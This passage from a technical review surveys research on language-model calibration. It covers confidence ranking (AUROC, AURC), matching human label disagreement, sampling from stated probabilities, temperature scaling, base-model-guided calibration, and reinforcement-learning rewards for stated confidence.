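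The original survey is hard to repeat on the most capable models. Tao and colleagues could not compute token-based confidence for Claude models or OpenAI's reasoning models, which do not expose the necessary probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked developers' public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The evidence that AUROC rises with accuracy therefore comes mainly from open models and from older or smaller closed ones.

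### Which kind of confidence orders errors best?

Content moderation platforms can use confidence ranking to send uncertain cases to human reviewers. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) built a test from seven safety benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, half harmful and half benign. Hu recorded whether each of six general-purpose models flagged each item, and compared three measures of confidence: the renormalised probability of the chosen option, a stated score from 1 to 10, and agreement among five sampled answers.

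Hu measured ranking by sorting the decisions from most to least confident. The error rates among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on form a curve, and the average height of this curve is the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve). A lower AURC is better, and a random order would give an AURC equal to the overall error rate. The last column of the table shows the error rate on all items and on the half with the highest token probabilities.

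| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated | AURC, agreement | Errors, all → surest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 13.6% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 17.3% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 20.5% → 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 25.5% → 12.0% |
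| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 32.2% → 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 46.4% → 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident, but withholding the least confident half of their decisions lowered the error rate more than withholding a random half would. Error rates were broadly similar when Hu withheld half of the items within each benchmark, so the gain did not come from dropping the hardest benchmarks.

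In every model, the stated score was better calibrated than the token probability but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing a confidence measure by its ECE would therefore give the wrong one for deciding which cases to review. The clearest example is OLMo, whose stated scores have the lowest ECE in the table but separate right from wrong answers hardly better than chance (an AURC of 0.305, against an error rate of 0.322).

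Withholding the less confident half of answers helped the more accurate models more. It cut the error rate by 68% in Qwen2.5 32B and by 51% to 59% in the next three models, but by only 23% in OLMo and 28% in Llama. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, often with high confidence, which left many of its errors in the more confident half.

Letter probabilities also partly reflect how the options are labelled. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and missed harms reversed in four of 12 tests, all with Gemma or OLMo. Part of these models' confidence therefore comes from a bias toward one letter rather than from the content.

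Agreement between samples was the worst measure in five models and about as bad as the stated score in OLMo. In the larger Qwen3 models, it had been clearly better than token probabilities. The difference may come from the tasks. With five samples and two options, there are few possible levels of agreement, and all cases where the samples agree completely get the same score. The Qwen3 models wrote an explanation before choosing among up to ten options, so their samples had more room to differ. The token measure in that study was also weaker because it averaged over the explanation as well as the answer.

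Tao and colleagues recommend another measure, the hedging in a response, such as "probably" or "might". Given the question and the response, a second model estimates how certain the response sounds. On average over the 80 models, this measure had better AUROC and ECE than either token probabilities or stated percentages.

The result may not reflect the tested models' own uncertainty. In Qwen3, hedging had a higher AUROC in the 0.6-billion-parameter model (0.763) than in the 32-billion one (0.705). Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignore the instructions and answer wrongly, and that the judge gives such responses low confidence. The judge may also recognize wrong answers, since it scores 79% on the same benchmark. The researchers tested how it interprets hedging words, but only in sentences it could not verify, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car. That test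 could not show whether the judge's own knowledge affects its ratings.

### What an AUROC of 0.71 costs

All these measures are subject to the limit that Yona and colleagues describe, an AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In one study they review, the average AUROC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In another, AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o mini.

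In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. The 52% figure follows from how they built the simulation. They gave each of 25,000 answers a score between 0 and 1, drawn from one distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, then converted the scores into almost perfectly calibrated confidences. The conversion hardly affects the order of the answers, so the share of correct answers withheld can be calculated from the scores.

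If the model answers only when its score is above a threshold t, it still gives a share (1 − t)^1.3 of its wrong answers and withholds a share t^1.8 of its right ones. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, it can give only a fifth of its wrong answers, so (1 − t)^1.3 = 0.2 and t is about 0.71, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence. The model then withholds 0.71^1.8, or about 54%, of its right answers, close to the 52% in the simulation.

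The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. If the model answered all of 100 questions, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong. Reducing the wrong answers to 5 means also withholding 52% of the correct ones, which leaves 36. The model declines the other 59 questions, and about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong.

A user who wants no more than 5% of the model's given answers to be wrong needs a much higher threshold, about t = 0.985 with the same two distributions. At that threshold, the model would answer only about 2% of questions and withhold 97% of its correct answers.

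That figure depends on the shape of the simulated distributions, because models with the same AUROC may have to withhold different shares of their correct answers. A model that is certain about 42% of its right answers, and gives all its other answers, right or wrong, the same lower confidence, would also have an AUROC of 0.71. It would have to withhold only 54% of its correct answers to keep errors to 5% of the answers it gives, because the answers it is certain about are all correct. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors and withheld answers instead of reporting a single AUROC.

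The simulated model needs an AUROC of about 0.95 to cut its errors to 5% of all questions while losing less than 5% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues say no current method reaches that AUROC on questions that depend on knowledge.

A separately trained predictor can do somewhat better than most of the measures in the review, at least on exam questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a model on records of which questions other models got right. This predictor's average AUROC over eight models on MMLU was 0.866, compared with about 0.825 for predictors trained on a single model's record. In a test with five models, a model was not consistently better at predicting its own correctness than at predicting another model's. Much of what such predictors learn may therefore be which questions are hard for models in general, rather than information about a model that is available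 only to that model.

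## Comparisons with human disagreement and known chances

The measures so far count each answer as right or wrong, but some questions have no single right answer. If a bag holds 70 red marbles and 30 blue ones, a model that completes "the marble she drew was" should give "red" a probability of 0.70. If 60 of 100 people call a comment rude, a model that predicts their verdicts should give "rude" a probability of 0.60. A model that gives "red" or "rude" 0.99 ranks the options correctly, but its distribution has far too little entropy.

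Measuring calibration against a single correct label can miss a model's failure to represent human disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that gives it a probability of 1 has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives no probability to the label that 40% of people chose.

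### Two yardsticks and a measure of distance

Some researchers get the correct distribution by writing questions that fix the chances, such as a draw from a bag with known contents. The correct probabilities are exact, but the situations are artificial. Others ask many people to label the same text and use the share who choose each label. This works for real texts, but the shares depend on who answered and how many people did. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 100 people will typically miss it by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of five by about 22.

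The two standards can conflict. People are bad at behaving randomly, so a model that imitated them perfectly would fail many tests with known chances. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* describes a game in which ten volunteers chose heads or tails 100 times while a program tried to predict their choices. Only 7% of their sequences passed a test of randomness, compared with 19% to 43% for three GPT models and 98% for a computer's random number generator.

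A common way to compare a model's distribution q with the correct distribution p is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It measures how far each one is from their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

With logarithms to base 2, the measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Unlike KL divergence, it has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it stays finite when one distribution gives an option zero probability. The table compares four models with people who split 60 to 40 between labels A and B.

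| Model's probabilities for A and B | Majority label first? | Entropy (bits) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Yes | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | No | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.24 |

By JSD, the model that puts the wrong label first is closer to the human distribution than either of the overconfident models that put the right label first. JSD therefore combines ranking errors with sharpness errors, and a lower value doesn't show which has improved. The same is true of total variation distance, another common measure. It is the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the distributions equal.

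### Draws with known chances

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* tests 12 chat models, eight of them alongside their base versions. In one task, a character draws an object at random from a mix of two colours. In another, the chances come from a short story, such as one in which lightning strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third task is to pick a whole number uniformly from a short range. The table shows averages for the eight pairs.

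| Task | Correct entropy (bits) | Drop from base to chat (bits) | Chat entropy as a share of the correct entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Word problems | 0.81 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Uniform numbers | 2.27 | 1.19 | 55% |

Adding the drops back puts the base models' average entropy within about 0.2 bits of the correct value on every task. However, these models gave the two valid colours a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54. The number task is therefore the fairest comparison, because they gave its valid options at least 0.82. The chat models' failure is more striking because the researchers told them to match the probabilities in the text.

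On the number task, the most probable number received 28% of the probability in the base models and 66% in the chat models, when the correct figure was 23%. The base and chat versions had the same most probable number in only 48% of cases. Adjusting the temperature alone would not have changed which number was most probable, so tuning did more than sharpen the distribution.

Some chat models also give the less likely option the higher probability. With 51 purple objects and 98 white ones, GPT-4o gave purple a probability of 0.245, not far from the correct 0.34. GPT-4o mini gave purple 0.998, apparently because the prompt mentioned it first. On the colour task and the word problems, a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any chat model did.

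Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sampled answers from the model instead of reading its probabilities. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a chance of 70% and B with a chance of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model had evidently identified the likelier option, but its answers did not vary between calls. For some targets, the gap between the top two logits was more than 14 nats. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

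They also compared base and tuned versions of three models on five stated distributions. After tuning, average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. However, the tuned Llama model reproduced a 70/30 split better than its base version did.

In OLMo 2, the distance from the targets rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased it by about the same amount. To check that the change in weights was responsible, Jang and colleagues added different fractions of the SFT update to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. The distance grew with the fraction, reaching 0.410 at 125% of the update. More training doesn't have this effect by itself, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining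 on code was slightly closer to the targets than the original base model.

Asking models to pick a number at random gives similar results. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that the tuned model's choices are less uniform in all 15 usable pairs. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that Llama 3.1 base models choose much more uniformly than versions tuned with four different recipes, and that the tuned versions strongly favour 7.

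Asking a model for the whole distribution at once works much better than sampling. When GPT-4o wrote out the target probabilities, its average distance from them was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for sampling. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. A test on 100 American opinion questions is more informative. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 imaginary respondents with different backgrounds, the distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the percentages directly.

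### Sentences that people read differently

In natural language inference, a reader decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most datasets keep only the majority label. ChaosNLI adds labels from 100 people for each of about 4,600 items. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), its creators chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed or models' predictions had differed from the majority label, so it is far more ambiguous than ordinary text.

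One item pairs a remark that Cuba would dislike being annexed with the claim that annexing it is a great idea. Of the 100 people who labelled the pair, 69 saw a contradiction and 31 saw no clear relation. Llama 3.1 405B also chose no clear relation, which counts as an error. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 such errors by the same model and found some ambiguity in all of them.

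They tested only base models. The table shows how often each Llama 3.1 model's top option matched the majority of the 100 people. MNLI and SNLI have three possible labels, and the task in αNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

| Model | MNLI (%) | SNLI (%) | αNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 51.0 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| 70B | 67.5 | 58.5 | 87.2 |
| 405B | 69.7 | 67.3 | 86.1 |

Larger models also had a lower JSD from the human labels, and JSD fell steadily while two new Llama-style models trained. The people who collected the labels had found no such benefit of size in older models. Even so, the JSD between the largest models and people was much higher than the JSD between two groups of people. Part of the improvement must come from better ranking, since accuracy rose too. Madaan and colleagues don't separate the gain in ranking from any improvement in how the models spread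 their probability.

### Tuning helps where people agree

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how tuning affects models' answers to such questions. Its 20 datasets cover surveys, moral dilemmas and other human choices, and include ChaosNLI. A model scores 100 if it reproduces the distribution of human answers and 0 if it does no better than a uniform guess. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

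In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum. Beyond that point, tuning lowered the score. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 points by lowering entropy.

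However, a base model that knows nothing about a question and spreads its probability evenly will match people's answers wherever people are evenly split. This may be common, because *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) finds that models' answers to US census questions are much closer to uniform than those of any human group. Tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but it generally stayed above that of the human answers, and their answers were no closer to people's. A model can therefore miss a human distribution because its entropy is too high as well as because it is too low.

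The other complication is that Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. On opinion questions, the average entropy of six models was 32% of the maximum when measured from token probabilities and 85% when measured from stated percentages. Compared with people, whose average was 75%, the same models were far too sharp by the first measure and somewhat too flat by the second.

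Models that write long chains of reasoning seem to do worse on questions that divide people. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which they class as RLVR models, with RLHF models built on the same base models. Each model estimated what share of people would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. On texts where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, the R1 models were closer than the RLHF models to the human shares in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Most of the R1 models were distilled, or trained to imitate the largest one, so the comparison tests R1's style of reasoning more than RLVR itself. Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step usually improved their estimates, so the problem was not reasoning in general.

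*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that one reasoning model gave almost identical answers each time it judged how likely something was, and that assigning it different personas did not make its answers vary as much as people's.

Ni and colleagues found that larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 87% of 30 combinations of task and method, but tended to come closer to the human split on divided texts in only 57%.

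### Emotion labels and what fine-tuning can add

A model could have the right average entropy and still be uncertain about the wrong texts. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. Four language models labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures, with no examples in the prompt. The researchers treated the share of responses that named each emotion as the model's distribution. They compared these models with RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on human labels from the same collection.

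| Model | Average JSD from people | Correlation of its entropy with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The language models' entropy correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with no correlation above about 0.22 at any single temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's distribution closer to people's, but little of the added variety was where people disagreed.

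The paper's title somewhat overstates how well the models matched the human labels. They matched people well on gratitude and love, which are usually signaled by specific words, but poorly on approval and realization. Even when all annotators had chosen the same emotion, the language models' average JSD was between 0.31 and 0.56, which corresponds to giving that emotion a probability of about 0.50 and 0.24 respectively. RoBERTa's average was 0.10, which corresponds to about 0.81. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which let the language models list several emotions at once.

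RoBERTa was thus more confident where people agreed and more uncertain where they disagreed. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data. The human entropies are also noisy because each comment had few annotators, and this noise lowers all the correlations.

Ni and colleagues provide a clearer test because they score predictions of the majority label and of the disagreement separately. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, another small model, to predict the share of annotators who applied a label. They trained it with squared error, a proper loss that rewards the correct spread as well as the correct order. The table compares DeBERTa with the best result from any of the language models, which stated their estimates as percentages. F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority label, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the correlation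 between the model's uncertainty and the variance of the human labels.

| Task | F1, DeBERTa | F1, best language model | Correlation, DeBERTa | Correlation, best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.745 | 0.721 | 0.336 | 0.274 |
| Negative emotion | 0.670 | 0.596 | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.631 | 0.547 | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| Hate speech | 0.495 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.461 |
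| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.578 | 0.741 | 0.020 | 0.230 |

On the three emotion tasks, the fine-tuned model was better at both predicting the majority label and tracking human disagreement. On hate speech it tracked disagreement better but was worse at predicting the majority label, and on chatbot answers it was worse at both. Fine-tuning on varied human labels can therefore improve ranking and spread together, but doesn't always. These results compare different models rather than one model before and after training.

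### When ranks and probabilities come apart

In a cloze test, people read the start of a sentence and guess the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia base models with human guesses for 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 responses. It analysed ranks and probabilities separately, whereas JSD does not distinguish between them.

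As models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their ranking of the human answers generally came closer to people's ranking. The largest model's rank correlation with people was about 0.48. Small models relied more on which words often follow each other in text. Yet the largest model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to a word that 75% of people gave, and models of every size similarly underestimated common answers.

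Some of the missing probability went to words that nobody had guessed. When Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities to cover only the human answers, the model still gave most of them too little, although it may have slightly overestimated the most popular ones. They call this miscalibration, but the volunteers' task differed from the one the model was trained on. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people offered nouns such as "hive", while a Pythia model also gave high probability to "new", which could come next in a longer sentence. People may also report their best guess every time, which would make their pooled answers more concentrated than the next words in real text. A base model could then be well calibrated on text and still seem too spread out compared with people.

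On survey questions, results for the top choice also differ from results for the rest of the ranking. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested five pairs of base and tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,998 opinion questions. The smallest base model chose the most popular human answer 27% of the time, about chance, and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B chose it 43% of the time. Agreement rose with tuning in all five pairs, and larger Llama models agreed with people more often than smaller ones.

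The models' full ranking of the options hardly matched people's. The researchers measured the share of option pairs that the model and the people placed in opposite orders. A random order would average 0.50, and the models averaged 0.48, with no trend by size or tuning. With four options, choosing the popular answer 43% of the time would lower this share to about 0.44 even if the other options were in random order, so the models' order below the top choice was no better than random. Moore and colleagues note that an earlier study with a different kind of prompt found agreement on the order, so the result may depend on the method. Their prompt also asked which answer the model most agreed with, not which one people would choose.

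The same models' entropy over the options nevertheless correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or more, compared with 0.2 for emotions. The difference may come from the human data as much as from the models, because a survey with many respondents measures disagreement much more precisely than three to five annotators do.

Larger models also have difficulty with the same sentences as people. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked questions about sentences that mislead readers at first. For example, after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked whether the man hunted the deer. In every model family, ranking the questions by the model's probability for the correct answer gave an order closer to the ranking by people's accuracy when the model was larger. Instruction tuning had little effect on the models' ranking.

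## Experiments in repairing confidence, and using it

Trying to repair a model's calibration helps show what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning only multiplied the logits by a constant, a single temperature would undo it. So when one temperature removes most of the calibration error, the main problem was the scale of the logits. If much of the error remains, the problem includes something a temperature cannot change, such as which option the model ranks first.

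Removing a model's calibration error does not show that its confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answer on every two-option question and is right on 60% of them. A temperature of 11.3 lowers its confidence to 0.60 and removes the calibration error, but the AUROC stays at 0.5.

### Fitting one temperature

Fitting a temperature means choosing the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers. With two options, the temperature divides the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by T. For example, T = 2.5 reduces the log-odds of a 0.90 probability from 2.20 to 0.88, which lowers the probability to 0.71.

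Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested temperature adjustment on an early RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but T = 2.5 largely corrected it on three different evaluations. Because one value worked for all three, RLHF had probably mostly rescaled this model's logits. This fits earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models had bias scores close to those of a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot repair.

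In Hu's moderation benchmark, where a model decides whether to flag a text, the fitted temperatures range from 2.7 to 9.0. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of about 1,400 items, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 such splits.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
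| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

In five of the six models, the error falls to about 0.05 or less, so most of their overconfidence came from the scale of their logits. The original probabilities were extreme. For example, Qwen2.5 7B is right on about 80% of the items, and for a temperature of 8.1 to turn one of its probabilities into 0.80, the original odds must have been about 75,000 to 1.

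Llama 3.1 8B still has an ECE of 0.118 because part of its problem is a bias towards flagging. Hu's error rates imply that Llama is right on only about 40% of the less confident half of its decisions. With two options, the chosen one has a probability of at least 0.5 at any temperature, so Llama's confidence in these decisions stays at least about 0.10 too high. Subtracting a constant from the logit for "flag" could reduce the bias, but it would also change some decisions, which adjusting the temperature never does.

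More training can change the decisions too. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on a reasoning model's solutions, answered 81.5% of the items correctly, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary chat version. The distilled model's ECE was 0.109 without temperature correction.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a much larger temperature, about 47.9, in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR on questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. To fit the temperature, they treated this number as a two-option probability, right or wrong. Applying it narrowed the range of stated values from 0.5 to 1 down to 0.50 to 0.62.

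The temperature of 48 for stated confidence depends partly on a technical choice. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the fit has to replace it with a number slightly below 1. The result of 0.62 implies a replacement about 10^−10 below 1. If the replacement were one millionth below 1, a temperature of about 29 would give the same result. The 48 therefore isn't comparable with the temperature of 9 for token probabilities.

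The correction did not improve the ranking. Both before and after it, the model's most confident answers were right 66.6% of the time, and no confidence threshold reached the researchers' target accuracy of 75%.

### One temperature for several subjects

A temperature that calibrates a model on average can leave it miscalibrated in every subject. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two-option questions in history and law, always giving its chosen answer a probability of 0.90. It is right on 90% of the history questions and 60% of the law questions, or 75% overall. The fitted temperature is 2, which lowers every confidence to 0.75. The ECE over all questions is now zero, but the model is underconfident by 0.15 in history and overconfident by 0.15 in law.

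Separate temperatures would solve the problem. Using T = 1 for history and T = 5.4 for law gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.60. This also improves the confidence ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.70, because history answers now have higher confidence than law answers. However, separate temperatures require labelled questions in each subject and a reliable way to identify the subject of a new question.

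In Hu's results, OLMo 2 7B's calibration before any correction differed widely between two safety benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails, which contains chatbot replies with many types of harm, and 0.039 on Aegis. The temperature that suits all the benchmarks together, 2.7, turns a confidence of 0.70 into 0.58, so it would probably make OLMo underconfident on Aegis.

### Using the base model in place of labels

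Fitting a temperature normally requires labelled questions, but if the base model is well calibrated, its confidence can replace the labels. When the base model and the tuned model choose the same option, they are both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence should also be appropriate for the tuned model. DACA, an earlier method, uses only the questions on which the two models agree and fits the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

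If a temperature is fitted to make the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's, questions on which the two models prefer different answers would distort it. Suppose the base model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while the tuned model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Raising the temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for A up to 0.50 at most, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. Many such questions would make the fitted temperature too high and the tuned model underconfident.

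Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, introduce Dual-Align, a method that also uses the questions on which the pre-trained and post-trained models disagree. It compares the two models at each of the layers through which they process text. Applying a model's final output matrix to an earlier layer gives a rough prediction from that point. When the models agree in the end, their predictions differ little in any layer, but when they disagree, the difference usually jumps at some intermediate layer.

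Dual-Align records the logit of the model's predicted token in each layer, starting from the layer with the largest jump. A softmax turns these logits into weights that sum to one across the layers. The entropy of these weights, or layer entropy, measures how evenly support for the answer is spread. In the tuned models, very high confidence tended to come with unusually low layer entropy. Dual-Align fits a temperature to bring the tuned model's layer entropy close to the base model's, while also matching the final probabilities. Layer entropy counts for more on questions with a larger jump. The output is a single temperature, so the user needs the base model only for the fit.

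The table shows ECE on MMLU for three tuned models. The last column is the result of an ordinary temperature fit with labels.

| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Fit with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align comes close to the fit that uses labels in all three models. The low errors in the last column suggest that most of the miscalibration on MMLU was a problem of scale, at least when all its subjects are pooled.

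The results are weaker at other sizes. In Qwen2.5 7B, Dual-Align gave an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.103 for DACA, and in Qwen2.5 32B it gave 0.092, compared with 0.110. Searching for the layer with the largest jump may also matter less than the method's design implies. In Llama, starting three-quarters of the way through the layers on every question gave an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.024 for the search, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

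The method assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions at hand, which is less certain for problems that need long reasoning. It also assumes that matching layer entropy improves calibration. In support of this, Luo, Wang and colleagues prove that the calibration error is at most a weighted mismatch in layer entropy plus a constant that depends on the base model. But the bound doesn't require the constant to be small, so a perfect match in layer entropy could still leave a large calibration error. A user also needs the weights of both models, which rules out most commercial ones.

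### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Retraining can change the confidence ranking as well as the scale. One approach is to have the model state a confidence after each answer and reward it for accuracy and for honest confidence together. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) does this by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = y − (s − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at s = p, where it equals p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.60 earns 0.36 on average and a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also still gains by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

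Ma and colleagues argue that this combined reward creates a conflict. If a model's confidence tends to be higher on right responses, an update that makes right responses more likely also raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs its average confidence lowered. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards parts of the response separately. It gives the reasoning and the answer the usual reward for correctness. It penalizes the tokens that state the confidence by the distance between the stated number and a target. The target mixes whether this response was right with the share of responses to the same problem that were right.

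This penalty is the absolute error, which is not a proper loss. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and the target depends only on the individual response. The average penalty is then 0.40 if the model states 1, but 0.48 if it states the true probability, 0.60. Including the share of right responses in the target reduces this distortion, because that share is near 0.60 for every response to the same problem. Even so, removing the individual results from the target raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, while removing the group's share raised it only to 0.138. The individual results evidently help the model tell its right responses from its wrong ones, which the group's share cannot do.

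The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on five sets of math problems, with confidence either stated by the model or computed from the token probabilities of the whole response.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Stated | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| None (starting model) | Token probabilities | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.532 |
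| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.139 | 0.753 |

DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Its AUROC was 0.861 on MATH-500, compared with 0.782 for RLCR, and 0.914 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the AIME scores are less certain.

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR gives up accuracy to improve calibration. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is weak in mathematics. Among models that state a confidence, RLCR is only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than GRPO overall and is more accurate on three of the five sets. Its largest loss, on AIME 2024, is about two problems. The loss is clearer in programming. On one version of the LiveCodeBench coding problems, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR, 32.0% with GRPO and 31.4% with DCPO.

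A separate predictor could estimate confidence without changing the model's answers. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token statistics, but its AUROC was only 0.575. They take this as a sign that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation too much to repair later. But the GRPO model's token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.749, so they still contained useful information that the network failed to extract.

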